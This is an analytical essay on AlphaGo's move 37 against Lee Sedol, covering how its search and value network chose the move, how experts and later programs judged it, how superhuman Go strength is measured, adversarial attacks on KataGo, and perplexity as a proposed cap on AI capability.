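With 36 stones on the board, a player choosing an empty point at random would have picked move 37 about once in 325 tries. The network assigned the move a probability about 30 times lower, so it had learned from human games that people actively avoid such moves.

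The network learned from the games of strong players on an internet server. Over a third of those were handicap games, in which the weaker player gets free moves at the start. A top professional with two hours on the clock might choose quite different moves from theirs.

IT Brew rewords the 1-in-10,000 figure as the share of players who would have made the move, but that doesn't follow. Suppose one player in a thousand would play it 10% of the time and everyone else never would. The average would still be 1 in 10,000, but 1 in 1,000 players would sometimes make the move. For the same reason, the earlier calculation with 10,000 professionals holds only if they are all equally likely to find it.

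People also play some very unlikely move more often than they play any particular one. If a position has 200 legal moves with a probability of 1 in 20,000 each, a person will play one of them 1% of the time. At that rate, each player makes such a move about once per game. So it is no paradox that three days later Lee played a move with the same 1 in 10,000 estimate.

We also don't know how accurate the network is at such low probabilities. DeepMind had set aside a million positions for testing, and could have used them to count how often people played moves that the network rated at 1 in 10,000. But Silver and colleagues report only how often the network's first choice matched the move the person played. Even if the network's probabilities are right on average, they can be badly wrong for a single unusual position.

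The estimate also depends heavily on the training games. KataGo is a later open-source program that learns from self-play. In the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, its main developer reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, which makes it an ordinary candidate for a network trained this way.

### The version that played in Seoul

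DeepMind first described the changes it made for the Lee match in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) says the program that played Lee was similar in most regards to the one that beat Fan, but lists several differences.

The most important change was in how the value network learned. In the earlier version, it learned from games that the improved policy network had played without looking ahead. For the Seoul match, it learned from fast games played by the full AlphaGo system, including its search. These games were better played, so their results were a better guide to who was ahead. DeepMind repeated the procedure several times, using each value network to help play the games that trained the next.

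Both networks were also larger and trained for longer. The program ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, instead of 176 GPUs, and could evaluate positions faster. According to Google DeepMind (2017), the new hardware was rated to use about a quarter as much power as the earlier machine. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label the two programs version 13 and version 18.

The value network that judged move 37 was therefore better than the one in the 2016 paper. The 2017 description doesn't specify whether the network's training games still included a random move, or whether c was still 5.

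The search statistics for the move don't appear to be public either. For one position from an informal game against Fan, Silver and colleagues show how the value network, the play-outs and the imitation network each scored the possible moves, and how the search divided its simulations among them. Similar data for move 37 would show whether the value network or the play-outs favoured it, and how long it took to overtake the other moves.

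In September 2016, DeepMind released match commentaries by Fan Hui and the Chinese professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. The American Go E-Journal reports that they include some of AlphaGo's assessments during the games. But an assessment of who is winning doesn't show how the search arrived at a move.

### Was the move inevitable?

Bailey (2017) argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that a second AlphaGo, trained from scratch by the same method, might not have played move 37 in the same position, because training involves many random choices. Self-play might never have explored moves of this kind, and then the value network would not have learned their worth.

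The second version considers the program as it was on the day of the game. Bailey again concludes that move 37 was not inevitable and that AlphaGo "could easily" have chosen something else. She thinks the search picks moves at random according to the policy network's probabilities, so it might never have tried this one. She also found nothing in the 2016 paper to suggest that AlphaGo evaluates every legal move at least once.

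Under the published rule, each simulation instead takes the move with the highest Q + u. Every legal move is in the tree, and the bonus, u, for an untried move keeps growing until the search tries it. But Bailey is right that the search may run out of time before that happens.

Chance still affects the search in other ways. The play-outs are random, and AlphaGo randomly rotates or reflects each position before its networks evaluate it. Many processors update the tree at once, so small differences in timing can change the order of the simulations. Lee's pace also mattered, because AlphaGo kept searching while he was thinking and reused the relevant part of the tree on its own turn.

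This randomness matters most in the first few visits, when a single lost play-out can make a move look hopeless, but later it mostly averages out. After 10,000 play-outs, chance typically shifts Q by about 0.005, or a quarter of a percentage point of winning probability. AlphaGo would probably have played move 37 again in almost every rerun if it had rated the move clearly above the alternatives, but the choice could have gone either way if another move was nearly level. It is fair to say that the move was not inevitable, but Bailey's "easily" can only be checked with statistics that nobody outside DeepMind seems to have. DeepMind could have measured how often AlphaGo chose move 37 by running the same program on the same position a hundred times.

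Bailey also infers that the move's high value must have come from the value network, because the play-out predictor learned only from human games. That is likely but not certain. The play-out starts after the stone is on the board, so the predictor doesn't have to choose the move itself. If human-style play from there tends to favour Black, the play-outs will also raise Q.

More generally, she doubts that the move should have surprised anyone. Go has far more possible positions than people have explored, and AlphaGo played millions of games against itself. She argues that it would have been stranger if AlphaGo had learned only moves that people already played. This is a good reason to expect unfamiliar moves from self-play, but not to expect any particular one to be good.

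### What came from search and what from judgement

AlphaGo learned from human games which moves to consider first, and from self-play how to evaluate positions. Its search used those evaluations to choose a move, even if the imitation network had rated that move as unlikely. Without the search, AlphaGo would have played the move the imitation network rated most likely instead of move 37, which the network gave a probability of 1 in 10,000.

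This part of the process was quantitative. The search reaches unlikely moves because it runs so many simulations that the bonuses for those moves eventually exceed the scores of the likely ones. A team of professionals could do the same by agreeing to examine every legal move, however bad it looked.

Professionals in 2016 could have read out the plausible continuations of move 37 and still preferred White's territory, because they would have had to judge the resulting position. According to KataGo's developer in *What was so great about Move 37*, the move leads to no critical tactics that a player could calculate, and its plausible continuations are fairly obvious. The hard part is deciding whether the resulting position will turn out well for Black over the next 50 to 100 moves, which he expects is too far ahead for any human or machine to work out by brute force.

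As with AlphaGo Zero, this judgement came from a great deal of self-play. Silver and colleagues found that a single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as having the improved policy network play a position out many times and averaging the results, and it took 15,000 times less computation. Silver and Hassabis note that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did.

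Extra hardware alone added much less. When DeepMind ran the Fan version on 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many ordinary processors, its Elo rating rose from 2,890 to 3,140, and it won 77% of its games against the smaller set-up. The Seoul version later rated about 600 points above that larger set-up. Some of this gain came from faster chips rather than better training, but they are unlikely to explain most of it, because the extra hardware had added only 250 points to the Fan version.

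Move 37 therefore depended on both quantitative and qualitative ability. AlphaGo considered the move because it ran a huge number of simulations, and chose it using a trained judgement that professionals didn't share.

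## Was move 37 as strong and as inhuman as its reputation?

When AlphaGo played move 37, nobody could tell whether its evaluation of the move was right. Professionals could check it only against their own sense of the board, which the move contradicted. Stronger programs have since rated the move as good but not the only good one available, which is evidence against the common story that it won the game.

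### How experts reacted

Michael Redmond, an American who holds the highest professional rank, 9 dan, was commentating in English for DeepMind's broadcast. He put the stone for move 37 on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that the operator had made a mistake. The computer scientist Ken Regan wrote in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post published after the second game, that Redmond thought P7 was a more normal choice. A stone there would have supported Black's group in the lower right and prepared Black to contest the side White was claiming. Regan himself first thought that move 37, at P10, looked like a beginner's move, because White could answer at Q10 and firm up the whole right side.

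DeepMind's own staff were just as surprised. In London, the researcher Marc Lanctot watched with colleagues while Lucas Baker, who later wrote with Fan Hui about AlphaGo's innovations, explained the moves. Lanctot recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that the move surprised Baker, who paused before telling the room he wouldn't expect to see it in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan.

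RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* quotes Fan's now-famous verdict: "I've never seen a human play this move. So beautiful." *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that Lee had thought AlphaGo was based on probability calculation, but that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." The two descriptions can both be true, since AlphaGo chose the move based on an estimate of its probability of winning.

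Lee had already left the room when AlphaGo played move 37. Gigaom's *AI Minute* puts his exit at around move 36 and says he habitually went out to smoke under pressure. In a popular version of the story, he left in shock at the move. Commentators saw his empty chair and guessed that he had gone to wash his face and recover, and Regan imagined him turning red as he got up. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply by Dean's account, and more than 15 by Regan's. The longer figure may include time when he was still outside with his clock running.

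### Had people played such moves before?

After 36 moves, almost every game of Go has reached a position that never occurred before. RealKM is right that professionals had not played the move in this position, but this is little evidence that the move was inhuman. It is more useful to ask whether people had played moves of this kind.

Players discussed this the same day in emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, where Robert Jasiek pointed to Takemiya Masaki, a Japanese 9-dan professional famous for building huge areas in the centre. Takemiya had played reductions on the sixth line, pressing down on an opponent's area from above to keep it small. These let the opponent take territory along the fourth line, which teachers warned against allowing. Jasiek thought Takemiya would have approved of move 37. He named no games, though, and players usually make reductions once the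 opponent has a large area to reduce, whereas AlphaGo pressed down on a single stone on a side that was still mostly open. Takemiya's play is therefore a precedent for the trade, but perhaps not for making it so early.

Regan mentions an older case, the "Reddened Ear" game of 1846. The young Japanese player Shusaku made a surprising move towards the centre, and his opponent, a champion, realised he was in danger on two fronts. The game shows that a human could astonish experts with a stone in the middle of the board long before computers, though the move wasn't a shoulder hit. Professional opinion about the centre had also changed before AlphaGo. In the 1930s, Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru began opening their games on higher lines than tradition recommended, and many others followed.

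The forum thread also contains a second-hand report that Gu Li, a former world champion, and other Chinese professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and called it the level of a 4- or 5-dan professional. The person passing this on wasn't sure that the move was number 37. If it was, these experts thought it was a poor move but one that a middling professional would play, which conflicts with its reputation as a move no human would make.

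AlphaGo also played stranger moves than move 37. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan comments on a game the program played against itself. White's 20th move looks so odd that he assures readers it isn't a misprint.

So the move was rare, but it was a recognisable kind of move, and a player who favoured the centre as Takemiya did was presumably much more likely than most to consider it.

### What stronger programs make of it

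In March 2016, Regan asked who besides AlphaGo could check the human commentators' opinions. Three years later, KataGo could check them. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), from the online game-review service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo would have made one exchange (a move and the opponent's reply) first and then played exactly the same move.

This is good evidence that the commentators who suspected a mistake were wrong. KataGo learned from self-play, so it didn't pick up habits from the human games AlphaGo trained on. But its training method was broadly similar to AlphaGo's, and programs trained in similar ways can share blind spots.

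KataGo's main developer is more reserved about the move. By his account, modern programs' estimates of who is winning barely change over move 37 and the next few moves. Lee's reply was also fine, and both players had other moves that were about equally good. Lee played P11 rather than take the territory at Q10 because he felt he had to defend the upper side.

The first of these observations is weaker evidence than it sounds. A program calculates its estimate as if the player to move will choose well. Suppose the program gives Black a 50% chance of winning, and would give 50% after move A, 49.5% after move B and 42% after move C. If Black plays A, the estimate stays at 50%, however hard A was to find. The estimate changes only when a player makes a mistake or plays a good move that the program's search had missed.

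The value of move 37 depends on how much Black would have lost by playing something else. In the example, A is worth eight percentage points more than C but only half a point more than B. Move 37 should be compared with a move a professional would have chosen, such as Redmond's P7. If other moves were about as good, as the developer says, AlphaGo probably gained little by finding this one. He doesn't say whether P7 was among them.

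Small gains can still add up to a win, so a program can be clearly stronger than its opponent without any single move that explains the result. The developer says that programs often suggest moves that are only very slightly better on average and that professionals might not consider. AlphaGo made 106 moves in the second game. An average gain of a twentieth of a point per move would add up to about five points, and the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) puts the final margin at "a few points".

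### Did the move win the game?

Google DeepMind (2026) says the move "proved to be decisive". Silver says in *AI Finds A Way* that it formed a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game. Gigaom makes the strongest claim, that the move lost Lee the game.

Move 37 was probably not decisive in the ordinary sense that AlphaGo would have lost without it, since the programs' analysis showed other good options for Black. Regan wrote at the time that, in analytical terms, the move did not win the game. He cited an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady lead over the last part of the game.

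Other observers blamed the defeat on different parts of the game. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, quotes Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan professional, who thought that Lee had played safe and then lost through mistakes in overtime, when he had only 60 seconds per move. The British Go Association says AlphaGo outclassed Lee in the centre in the middle game. Kim Myungwan, another 9-dan commentator, said at around move 150 that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps by not starting a fight at the top of the board.

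Lee himself did not identify a turning point. In American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), he says he never felt he was leading, from the beginning. Move 37 is not the cause of the defeat in any of these accounts, and they disagree too much for any one of them to deserve much weight.

Hassabis argues that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. But AlphaGo chose all its later moves with the stone already on the board, so it could steer towards fights in which the stone would help. A stone near the centre that survives to the end will often look well placed in hindsight. AlphaGo also didn't need to predict the particular pattern that arose, because its value network estimated only who would win.

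Anyone with a strong Go program could test whether move 37 was decisive. Two equal copies of the program would play several hundred games from the position after move 37, and several hundred more in which Black plays P7 instead. The difference in Black's win rate would show how much the move was worth, and if Black won about as often in both sets, the move was not decisive.

The move may have hurt Lee in another way, by using up his time. He spent between a tenth and an eighth of his two hours on the reply, and according to Yoo, he went wrong in overtime. Regan considered the move a psychological blow and compared it with Garry Kasparov's match against Deep Blue, in which he estimates Kasparov played 200 rating points below his usual form. But this kind of harm comes from surprise, so a bad move could cause it too. AlphaGo also used up its two hours, so we can't say how much the lost minutes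 mattered.

### Can experts explain it?

Fan told a reporter in Seoul that he found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. Kierulf (2016) gave a more concrete explanation the same day in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, which connects the move with two earlier ones. Move 15 was a peep, a stone that threatens to cut two enemy stones apart. Professionals usually play this peep much later, and never before extending along the bottom. AlphaGo came back to the area with move 29, and Kierulf thinks move 37 made the whole plan work. Black ended up with ten points of territory there.

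So within a day, experts could explain the move's purpose. Silver goes further, saying that people now consider the move reasonable and that it is "part of Go knowledge now".

Fan wasn't a typical observer, because he had been playing against AlphaGo for five months as DeepMind's adviser and knew that the program had chosen the move. It is much easier to find reasons for a move once you trust the player who made it. Redmond suspected an operator's error and at first saw no reason for the move. Kierulf was writing after AlphaGo had won.

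A stricter test would be whether an explanation helps people make the right choice in new positions. Researchers could show players pairs of similar positions where the high shoulder hit is good in only one, and see whether those who had heard the explanation chose better. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone can explain the move in this practical sense. He argues that the choice rests on an overall feeling about which positions are preferable, and that most verbal explanations would satisfy curiosity without helping anyone play. Where today's professionals judge the move differently from those of 2016, he thinks the difference comes mainly from practice with strong programs.

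In a remark that fits this view, the Chinese world champion Zhou Ruiyang said that AlphaGo's play makes professionals feel more free, and that "no move is impossible to play anymore" (Google DeepMind, 2017). Players who drop a rule against fifth-line shoulder hits will try more of them, but they still have to learn when one is good.

People can therefore understand the purpose of move 37, but only partly why it was a good move. That doesn't make it alien, because professionals also choose many of their own moves by feel and find it hard to tell a weaker player exactly why one move is better than another.

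### Lee's move 78

Lee was losing the fourth game when he played move 78, to which AlphaGo's imitation network gave the same low probability as move 37. In *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016), Redmond compares Lee's strategy with that of a 19th-century Japanese master. Lee took territory early, let AlphaGo build a large area of influence, and then tried to break into it. He had been trying this since the second game without success. With move 78, he wedged a white stone between two black ones at L11, in the middle of AlphaGo's area.

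IBTimes UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* (2016) reproduces a tweet in which Hassabis himself paired the two moves, predicting that people would discuss both for a very long time.

AlphaGo answered at K10. Hassabis tweeted that this was a mistake, and that AlphaGo did not detect it until around move 87. Its estimate of its chances stayed high for about eight more moves while its position got worse. DeepMind's engineers looked for a fault in the program. IT Brew reports that they found none, and quotes team member Ioannis Antonoglou as saying that the bug was Lee's ingenious move.

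AlphaGo probably replied badly to Lee's wedge in game 4 because its imitation network gave the move such a low probability that the search had spent few simulations on it, and so had little earlier work to reuse. A contributor suggests this in the thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. AlphaGo took its usual minute or so to answer, but another contributor doubts that a longer search would have helped, since the program needed eight more moves to detect the problem. According to DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*, Lee said after the game that the program responded badly when he made an unexpected move.

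However, the wedge had a flaw. Solomon argues that Black should have replied at L10, which attacks the white stone from below and threatens to capture it. According to the thread that apetresc (2016) opened on the day of the game, Kim Myungwan and Lee Hajin, commentating for American viewers, couldn't make the wedge work against a correct answer. Redmond called the move "really brilliant" after the game, but by the next day he was convinced that it didn't work.

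The right answer to the wedge, L10, was hard for human players to find too. An Younggil, a Korean professional, said he didn't notice it while watching. Solomon couldn't find it in the online commentaries of Gu Li or Ke Jie, two of the best players in the world. Gu reportedly called the wedge divine.

An amateur later tested the position with Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. It estimated Black's winning chances at above 80% before the wedge, and it never considered the wedge for White, even in a search of about five million simulations. When the amateur played the wedge, Leela Zero made the same mistake in reply as AlphaGo and followed AlphaGo's moves until move 83, when it chose a different one. Two copies of the program then played out the rest of the game, and Black won.

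If that result is right, AlphaGo could still have won after its mistake at move 79, and it lost only because of later errors. But the result comes from one game between identical copies, and both had missed the best reply. Leela Zero learned without human games, so a habit of expecting human moves can't explain why it overlooked the wedge.

Solomon still thinks move 78 was Lee's best choice, and the two judgements are compatible. A losing player gains nothing from safe moves if the opponent can answer them correctly, so it makes sense to play the move that is hardest to answer, even if it fails against perfect play. The wedge was an excellent practical decision, and it changed the course of a game much more visibly than move 37 did.

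The same measure of rarity thus picks out a sound move by a machine and an unsound one by a human.

Moves 37 and 78 also called for different skills. KataGo's developer says that programs are far better than people at choosing between many reasonable moves when there are no sharp tactics to calculate, as with move 37. They are weakest in long, precise fights like the one move 78 led to, where professionals can still occasionally out-calculate the best programs.

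Even in the area where programs are strongest, he places them on the same scale as people. Better intuition about the position also lets a top professional find moves that most strong amateurs would never consider. On this view, AlphaGo's judgement of move 37 was better than a professional's by roughly as much as a professional's is better than an amateur's. AlphaGo's judgement could still be qualitatively superior in the sense used here if no realistic number of amateurs could make up for one professional's judgement, which depends on how far apart the players are.

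## How is the distance above human ability measured?

The case for calling a Go program's judgement qualitatively superior depends on how far above professionals it plays. A small lead might disappear if people had more time or could consult each other, while a very large one might not. Go players measure the gap by how often one player beats another, or by how big a head start the weaker player needs for an even game.

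### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess around 1960. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. For example, the AlphaGo version that beat Lee rated 3,739 and the one that beat Fan Hui rated 3,144. The difference is 595 points, 10^(−595/400) is about 0.033, and 1 / 1.033 is about 0.97. The Seoul version should therefore win about 97 of every 100 games against its predecessor.

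In 2017 Silver and colleagues published ratings for four versions:

| Version | Known for | Rating | Expected score against the version above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 97% |
| AlphaGo Master | Beating Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, May 2017 | 4,858 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learning from self-play alone, 2017 | 5,185 | 87% |

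AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master, so the formula's prediction of 87% was close.

The distance between these programs and people is much less certain. When programs play only each other, their ratings can climb unrealistically high compared with human ones. DeepMind therefore included its matches against Fan and Lee in the calculation, but they totalled only ten games. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. With only five games, that result is statistically compatible with anything from a deficit of about 160 points to a lead of more than 900.

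Playing more games doesn't help much in measuring the gap if one side wins them all. Around New Year 2017, Master played 60 fast online games against leading professionals and won every one. That record implies a lead of at least about 500 rating points, but the true lead could be 1,000 or 5,000, since either would very likely produce the same result.

Elo ratings also ignore the margin of victory, and in even games the margin can mislead. Ke Jie lost his first game against Master by half a point, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning rather than its score, so it would give up points to make a win safer. The half point doesn't mean Ke Jie came close to winning.

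### Handicap stones

When one Go player almost always beats another, a handicap can measure the distance between them. The weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones on the board before White's first move. The distance is the number of stones at which each side wins about half the games.

Players can convert stones into points. In an even game Black moves first, and White receives compensation points, called komi, which the American Go teacher Nate Morse puts at about 7.5 for a fair game. So moving first puts a player about 7 points ahead of a level position and moving second about 7 behind, which makes an extra move worth roughly 14 points.

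With two stones, Black gets the first move without giving White the normal komi, plus one extra move. These advantages are worth about 7 and 14 points, or about 21 in total, but this is a rough estimate because the value of a free move depends on where the other stones are. In an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, Morse puts two stones at about 18 points.

DeepMind estimated that Master was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee. But the estimate came from games between the two programs, and DeepMind warned that Master did not have the same advantage over top human players. A new version may beat an old one partly by exploiting weaknesses that people don't share.

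### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026, KataGo gave Shin Jinseo, a South Korean professional ranked first in the world, a two-stone handicap in a three-game match in Seoul. Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second by 4.5 points, which *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes as the first official win by a professional against KataGo, though with the handicap. He won the last game by 11.5 points in 221 moves, taking the match 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*).

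If Shin started the last game about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, KataGo gained only 7 points on him. Morse notes that this is about the value of moving first, so in theory Shin could have kept the score close in an even game without komi. Morse rejects that idea as absurd. The last game was also Shin's best of the three. The same subtraction gives KataGo a gain of 14 points in the second game and presumably more than 18 in the first, for an average gain of more than 13.

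Other professionals have done much worse at this handicap. FineArt, a Go program made by the Chinese company Tencent, regularly gives them two stones in casual online games at a minute per move. Morse says it wins about 90% of these games, and slightly fewer against the very best players. If Shin had a 10% chance of winning each game, he would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time, and with a 15% chance, about 6%. So he probably had better chances than the professionals who play FineArt, either because he is stronger or because the conditions were easier.

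The conditions favoured Shin. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds per move in overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. In 2016, AlphaGo could compute during Lee's thinking time.

KataGo also has a mode for handicap games, which Morse believes was switched off or turned down. By default, the program chooses moves as if its opponent will reply as well as it would, so it avoids a trap that would lose a fraction of a point against the best reply, even if a person would almost never find that reply. KataGo learns the handicap mode by playing against copies of itself that search less, which trains it to take more risks against weaker opponents. In chess, networks trained to start with a piece missing have beaten grandmasters despite starting without a knight.

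KataGo's settings in the first game are in some doubt. Its first move was a strange approach to a corner stone, which Morse considers extremely unlikely in the normal mode. Shin took the move as a sign that the program was trying to exploit him, and started too defensively.

Shin, in turn, adapted to KataGo. In the second game he chose the flying knife, a very long sequence of moves that fills much of a corner, because each move played there left KataGo less room to catch up and he had memorised the right answers by studying with KataGo. In the last game he deliberately gave up small parts of his lead to make the position simpler and safer, so some of the 7 points he lost were not mistakes.

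KataGo's lead over Shin is therefore probably more than two stones, at least when it uses its full time and its handicap mode. The sponsors intend to hold the match every year. According to Morse, they may keep the handicap at two stones next time but let KataGo think during its opponent's turn and turn on its handicap mode. Repeated matches would give a much better estimate than these three games.

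Points can also be used to guess how far the programs are from perfect play. Morse thinks a perfect player would gain less than 14 points per game on KataGo, and perhaps no more than 7, because the best programs can barely beat each other. If he is right, Shin is roughly 30 points from perfect play, and no future program can be more than about three stones better than Shin. However, if the programs share blind spots, they could play close games against each other without being nearly perfect.

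### Better reading or better judgement?

In Go, "reading" means working out a sequence of moves in advance. Morse believes that Shin read better than KataGo in all three games but lost ground because he judged positions less accurately. Shin might read two completely different lines of play to the end of a fight and see that he wins in both, perhaps by 7 points in one and 9 in the other, but he can't reliably tell which line gives the larger lead. KataGo can, and it gains a fraction of a point each time.

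If Morse is right, KataGo's advantage is mainly qualitative. Shin made a similar point in 2019 after losing to HanDol, a South Korean program. "There was a big difference in judgment," he said, as Aju News reported. Morse's view also fits that of KataGo's developer, who thinks programs are weakest in long, precise fights.

Some of Morse's own evidence points the other way, though. He says that anyone who starts a fight with a strong program has already lost without knowing it, and Shin lost the first game after starting one. 羊城晚报 also concludes that top players have to avoid fighting to keep their handicap lead. If Shin were the better reader, fights should have been his best chance. Morse also thought KataGo had overlooked a clever tactical move about 50 moves ahead in a game against itself, but the program's data showed that its analysis had included the move all along.

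The evidence about search is also mixed. AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by more than 2,000 points without search, so its network's judgement alone was not superhuman. The same seems true of KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that without search KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and those players are far weaker than Shin.

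The search averages the network's estimates for thousands of positions, so part of what looks like judgement during a game is calculation. If each estimate were off by 3 points at random, the average of 10,000 independent estimates would be off by about 0.03 points. Real estimates share many errors, so the improvement is smaller, but a person can't average thousands of impressions at all.

But it is unfair to compare a network without search to a professional who reads ahead, since a professional who had to move instantly would also play worse. A fairer test would let both look at a similar number of positions. In an early version of their study, Wang and colleagues considered KataGo nearly superhuman when its search was limited to 64 positions per move. A professional can examine dozens of positions for an important move, so the amount of calculation can't explain much of KataGo's strength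 at that level. This supports Morse's view that the main difference is in judgement, even if he underrates the program's reading.

Letting human players consult each other doesn't seem to close the gap either. In May 2017, five world champions played as a team against AlphaGo Master, discussed their moves, and lost by resignation. The team had only five players, who treated the game as a light-hearted event, so their loss is only weak evidence that no larger team could have won.

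### Positions where amateurs do better

Ratings and handicaps measure how well a program plays in the positions that normally come up, but Wang and colleagues looked for positions in which KataGo plays badly. They used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, which played against a fixed copy of KataGo and was rewarded only for beating it. According to the summary in *Analysing KataGo* (2024), adversaries won more than 99% of their games when KataGo didn't search, and more than 97% when it did some searching.

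To win, the adversary first builds a small group of stones that is safe from capture and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo's network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, so the program plays elsewhere and still predicts an almost certain win. By the time its search detects the danger, KataGo can no longer save the ring, and it usually loses the game.

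When Wang and colleagues increased KataGo's search more than 2,000-fold, to ten million positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell only from 97% to 72%. Search can correct a mistaken judgement only if it follows the refuting sequence of moves far enough, and KataGo's network directed the search away from that sequence.

The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs easily beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle. A 97% score against KataGo would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, while losses to amateurs would put it far below.

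Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the study, learned the method from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public Go server, without computer help during play. He also won a game after giving the program three free stones. On the handicap scale, that win would make KataGo more than three stones weaker than an amateur, while the match in Seoul makes it about two stones stronger than the world's best player.

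PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, also needs qualifying. Shin was the first to win an official match against KataGo, but Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten it repeatedly without a handicap three years earlier.

Repairing the weakness proved hard. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences by training a new adversary against each:

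| Defence | New adversary's share of wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training | 91% |
| The researchers repeatedly trained KataGo against new adversaries | 81% |
| The researchers trained a new program with a different type of network | 78% |

The defences often stopped the attacks they were designed for. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring, which suggests that the programs had learned to recognise particular examples but not the general rule. A human player who understood why one ring was captured would be wary of all such rings.

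Morse says the obvious version of the attack had stopped working by 2026, because KataGo's developers had trained it on the positions it used to misjudge. He expects it has other weaknesses, including many that people would find harder to understand. To test how robust the current network is, someone would have to train a new adversary against it, as Tseng and colleagues did with earlier networks.

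Morse also finds such attacks uninteresting, arguing that every player makes mistakes and that anyone who hunted for Shin's would find some. He is partly right, since no researcher can make a professional play millions of games in search of a flaw. But a professional who lost a large group this way would be on guard in the next game. KataGo's network doesn't change between games unless somebody retrains it, so the same trick kept working.

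A system can be far better than the best humans on average and still be worse than amateurs in particular positions, so a high rating alone can't show that its judgement is better than a person's in every position. The average is also a poor guide to safety when an opponent can choose the situation.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for general models

Language models have no equivalent of Go's handicap stones, and their tasks share no common unit such as points. The lack of a scale became a practical problem on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested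 perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8 to the four tokens of a text. The product of these probabilities is 0.01, and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

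The measure takes little compute to calculate, applies to every language model, and usually improves smoothly as developers train larger models on more data. Most benchmarks, by contrast, stop being useful once models solve nearly all the tasks.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

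AlphaGo Zero illustrates the first objection. Silver and colleagues compared it with a similar network trained on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero soon beat it at Go. Perplexity on human games would have ranked the weaker player higher, because it measures how well a model predicts what people did. A perfect predictor of human players would give move 37 a very low probability, however good the move was.

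The same example shows why Kaplan worries about reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at reaching a goal without making it better at predicting text. Companies close to a perplexity limit could therefore keep improving their models this way without crossing the limit. They could also game the measure more directly, for instance by making a model slightly worse at predicting the kinds of text in the test while keeping its useful skills.

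Perplexity also gives no sensible starting point for "above human". Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people were worse at this task than even small models of the time, though those models were well below people at most useful work. A limit set in perplexity would need some other measure to relate it to human ability.

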